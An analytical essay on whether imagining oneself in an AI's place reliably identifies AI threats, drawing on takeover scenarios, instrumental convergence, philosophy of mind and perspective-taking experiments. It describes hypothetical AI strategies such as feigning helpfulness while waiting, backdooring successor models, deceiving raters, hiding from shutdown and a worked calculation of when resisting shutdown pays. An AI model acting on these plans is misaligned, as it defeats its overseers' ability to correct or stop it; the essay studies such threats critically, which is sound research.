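# The reliability of imagining yourself in an AI's place as a way to find threats

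## What the exercise is and what it would mean for it to be reliable

People who study the risks of advanced AI often try to foresee what a dangerous system might do by asking what they would do in its place. The answer is usually a plan, such as hiding their abilities during testing or copying themselves to an unmonitored server, which defenders can then prepare for. This is a form of perspective-taking, in which a person working alone, without new information about another agent, predicts what it will do by imagining being in its situation.

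The plan usually becomes part of a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. A scenario is one concrete sequence of events that a threat model covers. For example, a threat model might include an AI system sabotaging the training of its successor, and a scenario would be a story in which a particular system at a particular company does this one weekend in March.

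Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, the model produces something, a person or a program scores the result, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is often called the reward. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on AI risk researcher Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the example of a customer-service model that first learns to mimic transcripts of successful conversations, then improves using customers' satisfaction ratings. Developers choose the examples and the scores but not the inner workings that result, so a system can end up misaligned, with aims that its developers did not intend.

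An agent is a system that uses some model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. This is roughly how *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about AI catastrophe, defines "agentic planning", and it is broad enough to include people. In practice, an AI agent is usually a language model with tools (a web browser, a command line, an email account) that works through many steps without a person approving each one.

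### Who reasons from the AI's side

The clearest recent example of the exercise is in 80,000 Hours' July 2025 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where he led the work on threat models. He said he had spent a little time thinking about what his takeover strategy would be if he were the AI. The AI he pictured writes everyone's code and runs in a great many copies, but cannot yet do "total magic". His answer, at least as a starting point, was to "do absolutely nothing". The AI stays helpful and honest, avoids suspicion, and waits while people put it in charge of more and more. For much of the passage, Karnofsky reasons from the AI's side, talking about what "you" want as an AI. He also warned that "everyone's just making stuff up here".

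Three years earlier, Ajeya Cotra had used a different method to build a takeover scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people rating its work. Cotra describes Alex in the third person and asks at each stage which behaviour the training would reward. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so Alex will sometimes score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by telling the truth. She writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about heliocentrism. This is an argument about incentives, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what Cotra would do in Alex's position.

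Other parts of her text rely more on imagination. She compares Alex to baristas who act more charming to get tips, researchers who manipulate their statistics, and deep-cover spies. Her last step, where Alex's best strategy changes from pleasing its raters to taking control of its own rewards, is a judgement about what a capable planner in Alex's position would see as the best move. That judgement is hard to check without imagining oneself in that position.

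Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, also combines perspective-taking with other reasoning. It sets aside why AI systems would attack and assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. Its central argument is arithmetic, which doesn't require imagining being an AI. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The appendix does take the AIs' perspective, with their goal fixed in advance. Karnofsky notes that people could shut down the servers, infers that the AIs would need a safe base, and works out how they might get one by recruiting human allies, faking normal activity on a company's machines, or striking a deal with a government.

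So a famous takeover scenario is not necessarily a product of this exercise. Findings about how well people predict other minds are relevant to Karnofsky's waiting strategy and Cotra's last step, but they have little bearing on the estimate of how many copies a data centre could run.

### The parts of the exercise

A person who asks "what would I do if I were the AI?" first has to supply a goal, some knowledge, a set of abilities, and constraints on action. The person then thinks the position through and comes up with a plan and, usually, a feeling about how likely the whole scenario is.

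A small change in the assumptions can reverse the plan. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected that an AI that waits may never get its chance, because a newer model with other goals could replace it. Karnofsky agreed, and within a minute or so he had switched from waiting to sabotage, with the same imagined goal. He reasoned that an AI facing replacement would want to make its successors loyal to it, so it would quietly plant backdoors in other AIs or interfere with their training. It might also disrupt the work of alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the aims their developers intend.

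The imagined AI's goal matters even more. In its section "If I was the AI", the essay *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest* runs the thought experiment with the author's own values. The author imagines having been created by aliens who have other aims and may not treat their creation as an equal, and mostly chooses to cooperate. The author would bargain for decent treatment, go along with creators whose project is good enough, and answer mistreatment with proportionate harm. The author would consider takeover only if the aliens did something abhorrent, such as torturing puppies, and persuasion looked hopeless, and even then would want the aliens to end up better off. The author concedes that this conclusion suits a human author and that entities that think very differently might reach others. Both this exercise and Karnofsky's produced a plan that fit the starting goal, a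 negotiation from a liking for fairness here and a takeover strategy from a takeover goal in Karnofsky's, so neither result is evidence about which goals a real system would have.

Steven Adler's account of a crisis simulation makes these parts unusually easy to see. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025) describes an afternoon in a conference room with about a dozen people, playing through the world of *AI 2027*, a report that forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2027, with AI systems speeding up their own development. Adler played the AI. Another person played the US President, another the chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

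| Part of the exercise | In Adler's session |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Dice set it: his AI was not evil, but had to put its own preservation above what was right for humanity |
| Knowledge | Whatever Adler knew about AI and could learn at the table |
| Abilities | The game raised them every round, including the AI's skill at training stronger AI |
| Constraints | The choices of the other players |
| Deliberation | Adler's own thinking |
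| Outputs | The AI's moves, and a change in how Adler thinks about AI risk |

The dice are useful because they take the choice of goal away from the player, who might otherwise give the AI his own values or those of a film villain. But somebody had to decide which goals the dice could select, and how often. If hostile AIs turn up in half of such games, that frequency comes from the game's design and isn't evidence of how often companies will build them.

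The deliberation has no such safeguard. Adler remarks that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans are probably all worse than what a real one could devise. His own abilities stay the same even if the game raises his character's each round. If he finds a route to victory, and the game has the abilities and defences about right, a cleverer planner has at least that route open to it. If he finds none, that shows little, because a cleverer planner might still find one. Even a winning route doesn't predict the actions of a cleverer planner, who may prefer another.

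The person doing the imagining may also produce what is really a human character instead of an AI. *Agent 002*, a takeover story by the economist Jakub Growiec (2025), opens with the point that the gods of the ancient Greeks behaved like ancient Greeks, and the aliens of mid-twentieth-century science fiction had the fears of that era. Whether a human mind can stand in for an AI depends on how much the two have in common.

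A threat can feel likely even to people who don't have much of a plan for how it would happen. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another such game, with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials in the room. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players spent a few months unplugging servers around the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, whether by social engineering, by hacking or by "something we'd never even think of". Their estimate therefore rested partly on a plan that nobody in the room had thought of.

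### Finding threats and estimating their probability

People use the exercise to find candidate threats that somebody ought to check, and to estimate how probable those threats are. Karnofsky's work at Anthropic, as he describes it to 80,000 Hours, calls for both. It includes saying which uses of AI the company should try to prevent and how high a priority each one is.

When the exercise is used to find threats, a wrong answer wastes only the effort of checking it. Imagining an AI's behavior led Karnofsky to suggest watching for opportunities AI systems have to meddle with AI training, and paying attention to the bonds people form with AI companions, which a patient AI could use to build a political following. These suggestions may be worth acting on even if he is wrong about most of what such an AI would do.

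Estimating is harder, because the imagined deliberation covers only one stretch of the road to a catastrophe. For a single route to harm one can write

P(harm by this route) = P(inputs) × P(plan | inputs) × P(success | plan and inputs)

where the bar means "given". P(inputs) is the chance that a system with that goal, knowledge and freedom of action ever exists. Suppose it is 10%, that such a system would choose the plan half the time, and that the plan would work one time in five. The product is 1%. Perspective-taking speaks mainly to the middle factor. A person who comes away from a session convinced that the plan is what any clever AI would do has learned, at best, that the 50% should be higher. Even at 100% the product would be only 2%.

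Careful writers treat the factors separately. Cotra argues that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, her training method keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She says she adopts the first and last because they make a good starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. *Threat Model Literature Review* similarly separates a development model, which covers how a dangerous system comes to exist, from a risk model, which covers what it then does. Imagining yourself in the AI's place can contribute only to the risk model.

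The same survey summarises a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which estimation is a separate step. Carlsmith splits the case for catastrophe into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it. The first, which he gives 65%, is that building advanced, planning, strategically aware systems will become possible and affordable. Multiplying all six, he gets about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so the other five claims together, given the first, come to roughly 8%. He would add a couple of percentage points because a catastrophe could also happen in a way that breaks his assumptions. Imagining oneself as the AI might inform the claim that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, but it has no bearing on whether such systems will be affordable.

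### Precision, coverage and calibration

Each job needs its own measure of success. Suppose an analyst imagines 20 threats. Over the following years 10 threats occur, 4 of which the analyst had imagined.

Precision is the share of imagined threats that turn out to be real, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Coverage is the share of real threats that someone imagined beforehand, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Raising one often lowers the other. If the analyst brainstorms another 80 threats and 3 of them turn out to be real, precision falls to 7% while coverage rises to 70%. The longer list is better for an engineer who can test each item in an afternoon, but worse for an official who can act on only five items.

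Calibration applies to the estimating job and is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An analyst who gave each of the original 20 threats a 20% chance would be well calibrated, since 4 of them came true. One who gave each a 60% chance would have expected 12 to come true, and would be badly overconfident with the same list. An analyst can therefore be perfectly calibrated even when the list has low precision. But calibration alone is not enough, because giving every threat a 20% chance doesn't help anyone decide what to check first.

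The exercise has weak coverage of blunders, because someone who asks for the AI's best plan is looking for competent moves and will tend to miss bad ones. Karnofsky touches on this when he says that many AIs won't be rational and smart all the time, and that some may cause mayhem even where it is a dumb move for them.

Scoring an actual list also requires deciding what counts as a real threat. It makes sense to count a threat if it happens or if a fair test shows that it would have. Otherwise, useful warnings could be scored as false alarms, because sabotage may never happen if companies guard their training systems after somebody imagines it. The score also depends on how detailed the entries are. Karnofsky's Cold Takes story about stumbling into catastrophe includes AI systems that fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones, and he says his details are very unlikely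 to match the future. "AI systems fake results to please their raters" is much easier to get right than the full story, but a list of entries that vague could reach high precision without helping anybody decide where to look.

Nobody can calculate any of these numbers for takeover itself, because no AI system has taken over. The same Cold Takes post notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, and there are no past cases to show whose estimates are calibrated. But people can score smaller predictions with known outcomes: what another person will choose, how a burglar or hacker gets in, or whether a language model in a test will lie to keep its reward.

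## When one mind can stand in for another

Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about how people predict one another. One of their answers closely matches what a person does when asking "what would I do if I were the AI?", and it implies a condition for the method to work.

### Using your own mind as the model

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a version of this answer, simulation theory, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later did much to make it prominent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She pretends to have her opponent's beliefs and goals, decides which move she would make, and attributes that decision to her opponent instead of acting on it. Because she relies on her own decision-making, she needs very little information about how people in general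 choose their moves.

Imagining yourself in another's place works only if the two decision processes are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. It doesn't matter if two players have different tastes in music. But a cautious player will mispredict a reckless one if she imagines having the other's beliefs and goals but still weighs the risks in her usual way.

Some philosophers doubt that people often understand other minds by simulating them. In *Folk psychology* (reprinted 2011), Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols call simulation theory very implausible. The rival view is that people rely on an unspoken theory of how minds work. This dispute is mostly about everyday life, though, and someone who deliberately imagines being an AI is at least trying to simulate one.

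When imagining yourself in another mind's place fails, it is typically because your real beliefs mix with the pretended ones. Someone who imagines believing that Rome is in France will say that people there speak French, because she combines the pretended belief with her real belief about what people speak in France. She has to rely on her real beliefs because nobody can pretend an entire picture of the world. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, who defend simulation theory, accept that a person's real beliefs and desires affect her imagined decisions.

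When someone imagines being another person, most of what they carry over from their own mind is common to both people and does no harm. But a researcher who imagines being a language model about to be shut down pretends only a few things, such as running on a server and having a task to finish, and fills in the rest from their own mind. They may carry over the belief that shutdown is like death, or knowledge of where the company has installed its monitoring software, and the real model may have neither.

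Gordon distinguishes imagining yourself in another person's situation from imagining being that person in their situation, as an actor becomes a character. Asking "What would I do if I were the AI?" tends to lead people to do the first, which is easier. The result is self-projection, or expecting another agent to act as you would. Imagining being the AI requires knowledge of what the AI is like, which perspective-taking doesn't provide.

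The exercise also gives no warning when the likeness is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can imagine being a suspension bridge. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes how early biologists were misled for years by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes" to predict what it would produce. Some expected animals to breed less to spare the group's food supply, as a sensible planner might arrange. Natural selection does not plan ahead, and George Williams and others began to clear these ideas out of biology in the late 1960s.

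### Predicting from goals and rationality

You can also predict an agent without being like it, by taking what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

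Dennett, a philosopher, contrasts the intentional stance with predicting from physics and with predicting from design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The stance is useful when the physics and the design are too complicated to follow. Without knowing anything about a chess computer's circuits, you can predict that it won't take your knight if doing so would lose its rook a few moves later. Dennett also applies the stance to clams and thermostats. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts anything people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

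The stance can also be uninformative. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but only because he chose its desires to fit what he already knew it would do. We learn just as little about an AI if we explain its action by giving it a matching desire after the fact.

The two methods overlap more than this makes it seem, because I have to rely on my own reasoning to find the best chess move whether I imagine being my opponent or only ask what would win. But I can check my answer about what would win against the board, while my answer about what I would feel like doing in her place also depends on what I am like.

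Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, is an argument from the intentional stance. AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he condenses it to the example of a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. He had called such tendencies drives in *The basic AI drives* (2008), meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

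*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the thesis in its usual form. Some aims are convergent, meaning that achieving them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's current goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't need an urge to file their tax returns, for example; they file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

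### Staying switched on, argued both ways

Suppose a company has an AI system that is three weeks into a month-long calculation, and an engineer plans to shut it down tonight.

A person who imagines being an AI system about to be switched off with its work unfinished feels something like dread, and concludes, largely because of that dread, that the system would resist. As Bostrom points out, people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but an artificial agent need not. His argument that it would often want to survive anyway depends only on its goal. If the agent could help achieve a future goal by still existing then, it has a reason to survive.

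How strong that reason is depends on the situation. Let *p* be the chance that the calculation gets finished if the system keeps running, and *q* the chance if it stops. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to stay on succeeds, and *c* the cost of the attempt, measured as lost chance of finishing. For a system that wants only to see the calculation finished, resisting makes sense if

s × (p − q) > c

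If nobody else will do the work, *q* is zero. With *p* at 90% and *s* at 20%, trying to stay on adds 18 percentage points to the chance that the work gets done. But if a replacement would finish the job 88% of the time, trying adds only 0.4 points, and a failed attempt might lead the company to cancel the project. In that case, the same system with the same goal should let the engineer switch it off.

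The two methods can also give opposite predictions. Suppose the engineer offers to keep an exact copy running in place of the original. Most people would not agree to die just because a twin would live on, so simulation predicts that the system will refuse. Bostrom reasons that software able to copy itself needs to preserve its goal but has little need to preserve any particular copy, so the system should accept. If the engineer instead offers to keep the system running but give it a different goal, simulation could predict that it will accept, because people often let their goals change. Some even choose to have children while expecting to care about different things afterwards. A system that reasons strictly from its present goal would usually resist.

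If you imagine yourself in the place of an AI facing shutdown, you assume that it would react to its own ending much as a person would. *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest* gives a reason to doubt this: replacement by a newer model might look like death to a human, but an AI might see it as an upgrade, or have no relevant sense of continuing as the same self. The argument that an AI would resist shutdown to protect its goals doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does assume that the system has a goal that extends past the shutdown, understands that shutdown threatens that goal, and is consistent enough to act on that understanding. A system that aims only to answer the current question would not have this reason to avoid shutdown.

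### The charge that these stories are about people

Critics of AI takeover stories often say that the storytellers are describing themselves. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains that human intelligence came out of natural selection, a competitive process, so people's ability to reason comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but intelligence itself doesn't require those goals. Pinker is describing anthropomorphic projection, the mistake of expecting an AI to act as the average person would.

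The science fiction writer Ted Chiang accuses a narrower group, billionaires, of self-projection. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang observes that every technology startup wishes it could do the same, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors. One could just as well imagine a superintelligence that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. In his view, billionaires expect an AI to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves.

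Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance doesn't refute anything. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He is right that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but Chiang's point still matters for anyone relying on a list of imagined threats. If the people who made the list are unusually ambitious, it will probably contain many plans for domination and few of the things a less driven mind might do, and nobody can see that imbalance by reading the entries one at a time.

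Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, criticizes projection at least as strongly as Pinker does. He writes that people evolved to understand each other by imagining themselves in each other's place, which worked because "that which needed to be modeled was similar to the modeler". Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, he argues, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He therefore rejects anthropomorphism as a way of reasoning about AI. He adds that people picture a computer as humanlike even when they consciously believe it isn't.

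Pinker and the people he criticises agree on the main premise, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom makes much the same point in his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect an AI to want power. Bostrom replies, in effect, that an AI would have reason to want power even if it didn't value power for its own sake, because power helps with almost any other goal, including calculating the digits of pi. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise argues that a superintelligent AI would want to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation.

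This answers the charge that the argument depends on testosterone. Pinker also considers a version in which an AI does harm by pursuing a harmless goal too literally, but he thinks it absurd that people clever enough to build such a system would give it control of the world without testing it. He doubts that the conditions the scenario requires will ever exist, and a better account of the AI's motives wouldn't remove that doubt.

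The reply is also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky recalls the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. If you objected that an insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator might answer that an advanced insect would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer its own tastes. The insect has no reason to want different tastes, and the illustrator only makes this argument to save an existing picture, though it sounds like neutral reasoning about means. Someone can create a takeover story in the same way, by first imagining an AI seizing power and then finding a goal that would justify it.

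### From general tendencies to particular plans

Even where agents do converge on the same aims, knowing those aims lets us predict much less than most scenarios contain. Bostrom expects a superintelligent agent to pursue the convergent aims, but says we can't predict its specific actions, since it might think of ways to pursue them that would not readily occur to us.

Karnofsky predicts that an AI facing replacement would plant backdoors in its successors. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI would do something to protect its goal. It could interfere with its successor, copy itself elsewhere, make itself indispensable, persuade the engineers, or find human allies. If these look about equally good and it picks one, each has a 16% chance, or less if there is a sixth option that nobody has imagined. The argument from goals supports the 80%, but to predict which option the AI would pick,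 a person has to rely on facts about the system's options or go back to asking "what would I do?"

It is sometimes possible to predict in detail what a person will do. In an example from Dennett, Mrs Gardner learns by phone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will pull up carrying two people and a bottle of wine. This works because the eavesdropper knows the husband's goal from the call, and there are only a few sensible ways to achieve it. A person who imagines being a future AI has usually made up the goal and knows little about the options.

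Some philosophers doubt that even the general tendencies follow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time more and would probably fail. An AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

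Gallow tests the thesis by representing an agent's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds the agent would like better. He imagines drawing this function at random and asks which option a perfectly rational agent would choose. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. An option is convergent, in his weak sense, if the agent's chance of choosing it from *n* options is greater than 1 in *n*. He finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such.

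*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a different model and comes closer to Bostrom's view. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent acts in each region using whatever resources it has. The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the final states of all the regions. The state of some region, which could be the one where people live, may make no difference to the score. If the agent can collect resources there using only spare supplies, and get back whatever it uses, doing so never lowers its score and raises it whenever the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. So the agent leaves the region alone only if its goals give it a reason to. It will trade with others only while trading brings in more than taking would.

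The two results differ largely because the models make different assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares score only the final state and consider resources the agent can acquire without a net loss, so delay matters little to their agent, while it matters a great deal to Gallow's milk-fetching AI. Gallow's random draw of desires is also artificial, since companies train AI systems for particular tasks. He acknowledges that such training might make a desire to do those tasks more likely than other desires, but sets that worry aside. We can't use either model to predict how a given AI will behave without specifying its goal and circumstances.

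It is also harder to predict a planner that is stronger than you, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain with chess. When you play a far better program, you can be very confident that it will win, but you can't predict its next move. If you could reliably predict its moves, you could play as well as it does by making the move you expected it to make in your position. So a stronger player must sometimes choose moves that a weaker one would not predict. Dennett notes that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering, which makes prediction easier. But a weak player's shortlist may leave out the winning move.

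Predicting the result of a chess match takes much less knowledge than predicting the moves. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points over many games. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings.

This limit affects simulation most, because simulation produces the simulator's own best plan, as Adler recognised when he played the AI. To be sure that a superintelligent AI would win, we also need to know something about what it starts with and how much its greater intelligence helps in the contest at hand. Even a grandmaster can't win with only a king left, and the ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces.

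### Models that learned from human writing

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote these warnings before modern language models existed. These models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people making plans, lying, and pleading for their lives. This may give them some of the similarity to humans that we need to predict their behavior by imagining ourselves in their place.

Bostrom thought that if a digital mind were created directly from a human template, for example by scanning a brain, people might predict its motives from the ones it inherited, though he warned that the copying could corrupt its values. Language models inherit much less because they learn from what people wrote rather than from copies of their brains.

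Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it helps to think of a chatbot as playing a character. If a user threatens to delete it and it begs to survive, it may be doing what such a character would do in a story. They added that this isn't reassuring if the chatbot can send emails or spend money, because acting out the character can then do real harm. On this view, an AI could pick up human ambition from the many ambitious characters in its training text, without natural selection or the brain circuits that Pinker mentions.

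Later accounts developed the idea. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers had described their assistant so thinly that the model had to guess what the character was like, partly from earlier writing about AI. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers proposed that a model first learns to play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant. If this is right, reasoning about the assistant as if it were a person should often work.

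But a person who simulates the character still has to know which character it is. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that in a game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot may never have chosen one. If the user has it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Someone who imagines one coherent mind considers only one of the many ways the model could continue. *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest* makes the related point that a model that can play a misaligned character doesn't necessarily want to, and may have no stake in which of its characters appears.

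Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, makes an AI harder to simulate, because the behaviour that scores well may be nothing a human character would have done. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best Go player in days "purely by playing against itself", as Chiang mentions. It learned nothing from human games, so the persona argument gives no reason to think that a human could simulate it. Today's AI agents learn from both human writing and reward. People can probably predict how an agent talks to a distressed customer better than they can predict the shortcuts it finds in a long programming task, where an automatic test may have scored it thousands of times. To predict those shortcuts, it is probably more useful to ask what the test rewarded than what a person would do.

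People can also make the opposite mistake and treat every difference from humans as a lack. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe one form of this, anthropocentric bias, in which someone denies that a model really has an ability because it doesn't do the task the way people do. Chess programs examine millions of positions, which no human does, and still set traps that work. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of a similar error in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, arguing that dangerous AIs would work "neither like humans nor like runaway lawnmowers". Someone who makes this mistake may leave deception off a list of threats because a language model "only predicts text", even though a false statement can mislead a reader however the model produced it.

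### What helped the chimpanzee keepers

Animal researchers had a version of this argument long before AI. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony stumble on the trick and gradually get better at it, but a visitor might have thought the dog understood latches. Critics of research on AI scheming make a similar complaint when they compare it with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s.

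In *Emotion in Man and Animal* (1946), Donald Hebb reported that staff at the Yerkes chimpanzee laboratories had tried for two years to describe the animals' temperaments without anthropomorphic terms. This produced an almost endless series of separate acts in which they could find no order. When they instead used the words they would use for human emotions and attitudes, they could quickly describe what was peculiar about each chimpanzee, and a newcomer who knew these descriptions could handle the animals far more safely.

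Morgan and Hebb were mostly answering different questions. Morgan wanted to know what produces an action, and Hebb's colleagues needed to know what an animal would do next. A description can help predict behaviour even if it is wrong about the mechanism, much as Dennett would expect. But the keepers were describing animals they had watched for years, which were close relatives of humans, rather than just imagining themselves in a cage. When an animal behaved unexpectedly, they had reason to change their description. People who work with a deployed AI model every day are in a somewhat similar position, although developers may replace the model within months. People who imagine a system that hasn't been built have no behaviour to check their descriptions against.

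## Experiments on putting yourself in another person's place

Researchers who study how people imagine each other can often count the correct guesses, by asking the other person or by picking a dispute that has already ended. This isn't possible when people imagine being a future AI. Two people also have far more in common than a person and a language model, so if imagining another mind improves predictions anywhere, it should do so between people.

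### What people expect and what happens

Most people think that imagining yourself in another person's place helps you judge what that person feels or prefers. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), described an experiment to 336 people recruited online. One group would judge other people's feelings or preferences while trying to imagine themselves in those people's place, and a control group would do the same task without that instruction. About 68% of those asked expected the first group to do better, 16% expected the control group to do better, and 16% expected no difference.

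The three psychologists ran 25 experiments of this kind and found that the majority was wrong. In the first 15, participants judged strangers in pictures or short videos. They decided whether a face or a posture expressed happiness, sadness, anger or fear, chose the word that best described a pair of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether someone describing a happy childhood memory was lying. The psychologists asked the perspective-takers to do their best at "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". The perspective-takers seem to have tried, since they reported making more effort than the controls to see things the other person's way and took longer to answer.

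The perspective-takers were slightly less accurate than the controls. In one of the experiments with faces, the controls averaged 18.9 right out of 24 and the perspective-takers 17.4. To combine tests with different scales, Eyal and colleagues used Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Over the first 15 experiments, *d* for accuracy was −0.26, where a negative value means the perspective-takers did worse. Results varied a good deal between experiments. In one test with fake smiles, the perspective-takers did clearly worse than the controls, but they did clearly better than the controls when the researchers repeated the test. In the lie test, both groups were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing.

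Photographs give little information about a person, so nine further experiments asked participants about people they had at least met. Some participants predicted which activities their romantic partner enjoyed or which opinions the partner held. Others talked briefly with a stranger and then predicted which films, jokes or works of art the stranger would like. The perspective-takers' predictions were slightly further off on average than the other participants', and two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference.

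Over all 25 experiments, *d* was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. This small effect puts the average perspective-taker at about the 41st percentile of the control group. The paper doesn't conclude that perspective-taking reliably does harm, only that a thorough search for a benefit found none. Attempts to explain the loss by telling other groups to think especially hard, to trust their intuition or to copy the facial expressions they saw gave no clear answer.

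The effect on confidence was weaker and less consistent. Perspective-takers were less confident than controls when they judged strangers in pictures, and slightly but not reliably more confident when they knew something about the person. The pooled results showed a small drop in confidence that just missed statistical significance, so imagining another's view did not generally make people more confident. Participants mostly had a poor sense of how accurate they were. In the experiments with partners and acquaintances, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only a little above 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

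### Why less egocentric guesses can be worse

Earlier research seemed to show that perspective-taking works, but Eyal and colleagues think much of it failed to distinguish accuracy from egocentrism, the habit of assuming that others see, know and want what you do.

Perspective-taking did reduce egocentrism in one of their own tasks. Participants read that a girl called Vicki puts her violin in the blue container and goes out to play, and that her sister then moves it to the red one. They estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Anyone who gives the red container a high chance is treating their own knowledge as Vicki's. Participants asked to put themselves in Vicki's shoes gave the red container a lower chance than controls did (28% against 39% in one experiment). The less egocentric answer is also the better one here, but only because the puzzle's designers made sure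 that participants' own knowledge would mislead them.

Consider a married couple, Anna and Ben, who would give the same answer to 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. If Anna predicts that Ben will always answer as she would, she gets 80 right. Suppose she instead tries to take his perspective and changes 20 of her predictions, but doesn't know where they differ, so her changes fall at random. On average, 16 changes will fall on questions where they agree and make right predictions wrong, and 4 will fall on questions where they disagree and make wrong predictions right, which lowers her score to 68.

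If Anna is predicting a political opponent who shares only 40 of her answers, the same 20 random changes raise her score from 40 to 44. She knows no more about her opponent than she did about Ben. She has simply relied less on a guide that was usually wrong. When someone changes *k* predictions at random, the expected change in the score is

k × (1 − 2a)

where *a* is the share of questions on which the two people agree. An experimenter who studies only pairs with a low *a*, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats on the issues that divide them, will find that perspective-taking "works" even if nobody has gained any insight. To do better through insight, Anna has to make her changes mostly where she and the other person really disagree.

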